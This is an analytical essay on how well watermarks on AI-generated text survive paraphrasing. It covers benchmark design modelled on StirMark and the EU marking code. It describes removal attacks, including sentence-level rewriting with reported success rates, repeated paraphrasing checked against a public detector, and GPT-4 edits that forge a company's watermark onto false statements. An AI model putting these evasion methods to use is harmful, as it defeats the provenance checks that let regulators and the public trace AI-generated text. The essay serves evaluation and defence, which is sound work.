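This is strong evidence against mixing within those limits, but removing a watermark requires less than mixing. An essay can lose most of the words that carried the mark and still be easy to trace because it keeps its topic, structure and examples. Some of the attacks removed the mark even though every text was traceable. The origin test therefore means that the theorem no longer guarantees an attack will succeed, but it doesn't show that the attack will fail.

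Harel-Canada and colleagues also question whether a series of small changes can connect all good answers. In their example, *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are both good responses to a prompt for a story. Any gradual path from one to the other would probably pass through a muddle of both, which a strict judge would reject. Good answers may therefore fall into separate groups with no acceptable path between them. An attacker could allow temporary drops in quality or make larger changes, but either would depart from the simple walk in the theorem.

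The quality judges were tested against 795 human comparisons between altered texts and their originals. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for this task, scored 77 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. It was too expensive to run at every step, so the removal experiments used a cheaper judge that scored 70.

Those experiments covered the green list watermark, SIR and the adaptive watermark ATW. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the texts, which averaged about 650 words. An attack counted as successful if the text's final detection score was no more than two standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. On average, 26% of the attacks succeeded. Volunteers then compared samples of the texts from successful attacks with the originals and judged about 60% to be worse, which lowered the estimated success rate to 10%.

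These averages include methods that a sensible attacker would avoid, such as replacing single words, which never removed ATW's mark. Rewriting one sentence at a time succeeded in 50% of cases, averaged over the three watermarks, and in 25% after human review. The figures were 75% and 49% against one watermark, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether it was SIR or the green list. The human review was small, with ten volunteers and at most 20 texts for each combination of watermark and method.

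The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Zhang and colleagues report average scores for 200-token texts and used GPT-4 to check quality, while Harel-Canada and colleagues count individual successes on texts several times as long and had people check them. Longer texts contain more evidence of the watermark before the attack, and people noticed damage that automatic judges had accepted. The results suggest that a generic random walk can weaken many watermarks but does not reliably remove them while preserving the text's quality.

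### Stronger models and the two assumptions

All the models in these experiments date from early 2025 or earlier. Progress since then should help the quality judge most directly. Harel-Canada and colleagues expected that cheap reasoning models might become accurate enough to sustain such attacks. They suspected that language models judge poorly because they learn mainly from finished texts and rarely see drafts with criticism. If so, the weakness comes from their training and is not permanent. The score of 77 is best read as a measure of the judges available at the time.

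A stronger model's effect on mixing is harder to predict. It can replace an entire argument and adjust the rest of the essay to match, which could let the walk move between answers that no series of word changes would connect. Harel-Canada and colleagues tried a version of this with a small model, which rewrote one sentence and then made the whole document consistent with it. This method removed the watermark in about 20% of cases, less often than rewriting single sentences did. A stronger model might do this well, but their results do not show how much faster the walk would mix.

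Zhang and colleagues expected progress to favour attackers for another reason. In their thought experiment, a prompt has N good answers and adds a mathematical condition that only one of them is likely to meet. A model that follows the instruction has no choice of answer left, so it cannot add a watermark. In 2023, models could not evaluate even simple conditions of this kind. A model that could would still have to find the one answer among N, and for a long essay N is astronomically large.

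Larger changes also bring the attack closer to writing a new answer. Like the effort-based standard of Kuditipudi and colleagues, the theorem matters mainly when the attacker's models are weaker than the watermarked one. As unwatermarked models improve, its assumptions become more plausible, but fewer people have a reason to attack.

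## Benchmarks and deployed systems: does the StirMark way of testing carry over to text?

Zhang and colleagues and Harel-Canada and colleagues reached different conclusions largely because they tested differently. Image researchers had the same problem in the 1990s and addressed it with StirMark. Petitcolas and Anderson embedded each mark at the greatest strength that kept the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) above 38 decibels, applied a fixed set of distortions, scored each attempt to recover the mark as a success or a failure, and treated the watermarking program as a black box. All four steps have some equivalent for text, but the first is by far the hardest to reproduce.

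### Equal quality before the test

A designer can nearly always make a watermark more robust by making it stronger, but a stronger mark damages the image more visibly. Kutter and Petitcolas (1999) therefore insisted on comparing schemes at equal picture quality in *A fair benchmark for image watermarking systems*. The same applies to a green list, because a larger boost puts more green words in the text, so a paraphraser can miss more of them.

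Some text researchers now follow this rule. *ClockMark* (2026) compares watermarks that favour certain words with watermarks that, like SynthID-Text, leave each word's average probability unchanged. It sets the strengths of the first kind so that text quality stays comparable.

However, PSNR compares each marked picture with its unmarked original, and a text marked during generation has no original. Researchers can only compare averages over many marked and unmarked texts. A minimum PSNR of 38 decibels applies to every picture, but a text watermarking scheme could pass a comparison of averages and still spoil a few texts badly.

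The limit for images was convenient more than it was accurate. Kutter and Petitcolas warned that PSNR doesn't correlate with human vision and proposed a measure E that counts only errors large enough for the eye to notice. They converted it into the five-point scale that broadcasters use for picture quality:

Q = 5 / (1 + N·E)

The constant N is chosen so that a reference distortion gets its known rating. A picture without noticeable error scores 5, and one with N·E = 0.25 scores 4, meaning "perceptible, not annoying". Text has no agreed formula of either kind.

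### What the measures for text miss

The most common substitute is perplexity, which measures how well a reference language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as it would be with four equally likely options. ClockMark used Pythia-1.4B, a small model from 2023, as the reference. Lower values count as better, although dull and repetitive text also scores low.

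Perplexity is a poor measure of whether a text is true. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 change one or two words in watermarked sentences to make them false, and perplexity rose only slightly. They read a random sample of 100 results and found that 92 were fluent and either inaccurate or opposite in meaning to the original. In one example, GPT-4 changed Alan Turing's birth year from 1912 to 1950 and his nationality to American. A benchmark that relied on perplexity alone would accept a "paraphrase" that had changed the facts.

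Embedding similarity, which is how close two texts are in an embedding model's space of meanings, does compare the paraphrase with the original text. But it doesn't measure how well the paraphrase reads, and one small word can reverse a sentence's meaning without changing its embedding much. "The committee reached no compromise" has the same topic and almost the same words as "The committee reached a compromise". The measure may also favour some schemes. Petitcolas and Anderson suspected that an image watermark based on a particular model of human vision would do better in tests that used the same model to measure quality. A semantic watermark could gain in the same way if the benchmark judged paraphrases with the embedding model that the watermark uses.

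A language model acting as judge can assess meaning and style together, and it is cheap enough to run on thousands of texts. However, the human review by Harel-Canada and colleagues showed that its judgments can be unreliable. Judges also improve with each new model, so scores from different years are comparable only if everyone keeps using the same judge.

Human ratings come closest to what matters. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind used a watermarked model for part of its Gemini traffic and compared its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of the unmarked model. The difference was not statistically significant, and people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. This is good evidence that SynthID-Text does little harm on average. Such ratings would work less well for judging paraphrases, because a rater who likes an answer may not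 notice that a date in it has changed. Someone has to compare the paraphrase with the original line by line, which is slow and expensive.

None of these measures covers style very well. *Signature vs. Substance* (2025) describes a test of four text watermarks. The test uses linguistic features to check whether marked text keeps its writing style and whether robustness correlates with quality.

A text benchmark needs two quality limits, one on how much the watermark may degrade the text and one on how much the paraphrase may. Petitcolas and Anderson set a number only for the first, because StirMark's random distortions were nearly invisible. They also wrote that pirates often accept lower quality than owners do. A student who needs a passing grade may accept a clumsier paraphrase than a newspaper would, so the second limit depends on who is trying to remove the mark.

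### The same distortions for everyone

Paraphrasing is harder to standardise than a 2-degree rotation, which is the same operation on every computer. DIPPER has numerical settings for rewording and reordering, but a general-purpose model's paraphrases depend on its instructions and on random choices. A company can also change or withdraw a commercial model at any time. A benchmark could specify an open-weight model, its instructions and its random seed, but it could not simply distribute finished paraphrases, because every watermark produces different text to paraphrase.

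A larger difference is in the starting material. Everyone who tested an image watermark could use the same photographs. Petitcolas and Anderson found that their average results were stable after four pictures, although Kutter and Petitcolas noted that schemes effective on scanned photographs could be surprisingly weak on computer-generated pictures. For text, the language model and the prompt determine how much watermark signal the text contains before any paraphrase, and WaterPark's results for the same watermark differed widely between language models. A text benchmark therefore has to fix the models and prompts as well as the paraphrasers, and the test has to be repeated when new models replace them.

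Without a common benchmark such as WaterPark, even the ranking of the schemes varies between studies. SIR withstood paraphrase much better than k-SemStamp in tests by Schäfer and colleagues, but worse than SemStamp when Li and colleagues paraphrased web texts with DIPPER. The two studies used different language models, paraphrasers and versions of SemStamp, so this reversal does not prove that a fixed test would give unstable rankings. But the method claim requires stable rankings, and these have not yet been shown.

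### Success, failure and the amount of text

StirMark's scoring suited its purpose, because an owner who reads a serial number from a picture needs the whole number. Kutter and Petitcolas estimated that a useful copyright mark needs about 70 bits. Most text detectors have no message to recover, so text researchers usually report detection at a stated false positive rate instead.

Image researchers soon wanted more than a pass or fail result. In *Fair evaluation methods for image watermarking systems*, Kutter and Petitcolas plotted the share of wrongly read bits against the strength of the attack, with picture quality held constant. They compared two simple 100-bit spread-spectrum marks, one embedded in the pixels and the other in a description of the picture at several levels of detail. They fixed the quality rating at 4.5, compressed the picture more and more heavily, and repeated each test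 with ten random keys. The second mark clearly did better. A test at a single compression level might have missed this difference, because both marks could have passed or both could have failed.

This kind of curve suits paraphrase even better, because paraphrase weakens most text watermarks gradually. However, the strength of a paraphrase is hard to measure on a common scale. DIPPER's settings don't apply to other paraphrasers, and counting successive rewrites ignores how much each one changes. The share of word pairs that survive would be a more general scale. On that scale, a semantic watermark that worked as intended would remain detectable even when few pairs survived. A second curve, plotted against text length instead of attack strength, would show how much text each detector needs.

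### Passing a fixed list

Treating the program as a black box also carries over easily to text, at least for schemes with open-source software. Petitcolas and Anderson tested image programs this way because a program might correct a rotation before looking for the mark, and a fair test should count that in its favor. AliMark's detector should be tested the same way because it tries out split and merged sentences.

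But the attacks in the StirMark tests also used no knowledge of the scheme, since the distortions were the same for every scheme. Kutter and Petitcolas called their list of attacks a minimum. The text results confirm that a scheme can score well on such a list and still be weak, since Unigram withstood DIPPER fairly well until Rastogi and Pruthi adapted the attack to it. A fixed set of paraphrasers would not have revealed this weakness and might have ranked Unigram near the top.

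*MarkSec* (2026), a newer benchmark of attacks on text watermarks, specifies what each attacker can do. It warns that testing a watermark only against weak attacks, or attacks that are not comparable, may lead people to overestimate its security. It also cautions against reading its results as proof that watermarks are always sufficient or always futile.

A failure on a fixed list still shows that an ordinary tool is enough to remove the mark. A pass suggests that the mark will survive people who use ordinary tools without studying the watermark, probably including most students and office workers, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the mark would survive an organised disinformation campaign. A list of paraphrasers may also go out of date faster than StirMark's distortions did, since new language models appear every few months.

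### A detector that anyone can use

Kutter and Petitcolas also described an attack that no list of distortions covers. If anyone can run the detector, an attacker can make small changes and check after each one whether the mark is still there. They mentioned two defences, making the detector's answers partly random and making detection slow, but considered neither satisfactory unless the detector runs inside tamper-resistant hardware.

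Paraphrase makes this problem worse for text, because a paraphraser can produce any number of acceptable versions. Suppose a mark survives nine paraphrases in ten. If someone makes eight independent paraphrases and can check each one, the chance that all eight are still detectable is 0.9⁸, or 43%. For a mark that survives one paraphrase in four, the chance is about 1 in 65,000. Real paraphrases are less independent. In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, OpenMark was still detectable in 3% of texts after such an attack, so the mark in some texts evidently survives every paraphrase.

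Pang and colleagues show that people can use public detectors both to remove a text watermark and to make text that a company's model never wrote appear to carry that company's watermark. They propose adding random noise to the detector's score and computing that noise from the submitted text, so that an attacker can't average it away by submitting the same text repeatedly. They report that this works well against forgery.

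Robustness also makes forgery easier, because the more editing a watermark tolerates, the more false statements someone can add while the mark still points to the original company. In their experiment, about 94% of the sentences that GPT-4 had made false still had a z-score above 4. *On the Role and Future of AIGC Watermarking in the Era of Gen-AI* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists a text watermark that everyone can check and nobody can forge among the unsolved problems.

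### Text watermarks in commercial use

In June 2026, OpenAI, which had implemented Aaronson's text watermark internally, announced its support for the EU's code of practice on marking. The code includes a watermark for longer texts, so OpenAI has endorsed text marking in principle. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had all agreed to the new rules by August, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. OpenAI already uses Google's SynthID for images, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026).

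Google and Anthropic are the clearest cases of text watermarks in use. Information Age reports that Google marks most of the text its models generate. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models with text watermarks, including versions offered through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words, as expected for a watermark embedded in those random choices.

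Anthropic has not opened its text detector to the public, but regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and some other organisations can apply for access. Anyone can check files for Claude's signed labels. Independent researchers could in principle run a StirMark-style test on Claude, but only if Anthropic granted them access to the detector.

### What the EU rules require

Since 2 December, the marking duty in Article 50(2) of the AI Act has covered older systems as well as new ones. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", and allows for the limits of each type of content.

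Companies can show that they comply with the law by following the voluntary code of practice. Those that don't sign it must show compliance by other means. The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate on 8 and 9 July.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) generally requires two layers of marking for images, sound and video: a signed label in the file's metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text has no place for metadata, so one layer is enough. Plain text therefore depends on the watermark, which paraphrase damages. Providers may also keep a log of generated text for comparison, much like the retrieval that Krishna and colleagues recommended, but a log alone does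 not satisfy the code.

The watermark is compulsory for plain text longer than 200 tokens, the length at which Bontcheva and colleagues consider current methods to have at least basic reliability. In tests by Schäfer and colleagues, the detector missed most SynthID-Text watermarks in texts of that length after a paraphrase, though current methods may have basic reliability on unaltered text.

On robustness, the code names typical changes that marks should withstand. The table sorts the main ones by medium.

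| Kind of change | Images, sound and video | Text |
|---|---|---|
| In place | Noise, filtering, compression | Replacing words, look-alike characters |
| Desynchronisation | Mirroring, cropping, scaling, rotation, changes of pitch or speed | Inserting or deleting characters, paraphrasing, translating back and forth |
| Leaving the digital file | Printing and scanning, filming a screen, re-recording sound | Printing, scanning and text recognition |

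Grouping paraphrase with rotation makes the mechanism claim look more plausible than the experiments do. Paraphrase formally fits the code's definition of desynchronisation, which covers changes that move the samples and may also alter their values. But a designer who took desynchronisation to be the cause of the failure would try to realign the text, and realignment cannot restore replaced words.

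The list resembles StirMark's but lacks its settings. It doesn't specify which paraphraser to use, how much of the wording must change or what share of marks must survive. Providers must also test against deliberate removal and forgery, and they choose which threats are plausible. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they use their own, which the authorities can review. Two companies could therefore both report that their marks withstand paraphrase after using very different paraphrasers, the same problem Petitcolas and Anderson complained about in 1999. The code improves on StirMark in one respect, by requiring companies to report how accuracy varies with the length and type of content.

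The code's rules on access to detectors also depend on the medium. Detectors must generally be free, and open to the public if the public may see the content. For plain text, companies may limit access to verified experts until better methods arrive. The stated reason is that unreliable results could mislead people, but the limit also makes it harder to test rewrites against the detector. An earlier draft would have required a publicly readable watermark in images, sound and video, but in the final version this is only one of several options, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains.

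Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, for instance through a shared service or a public signal indicating which detector to use. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the code, will review it at least every two years. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage companies to help develop public benchmarks and reference datasets and to take part in tests where people try to defeat the marks, but this work is optional.
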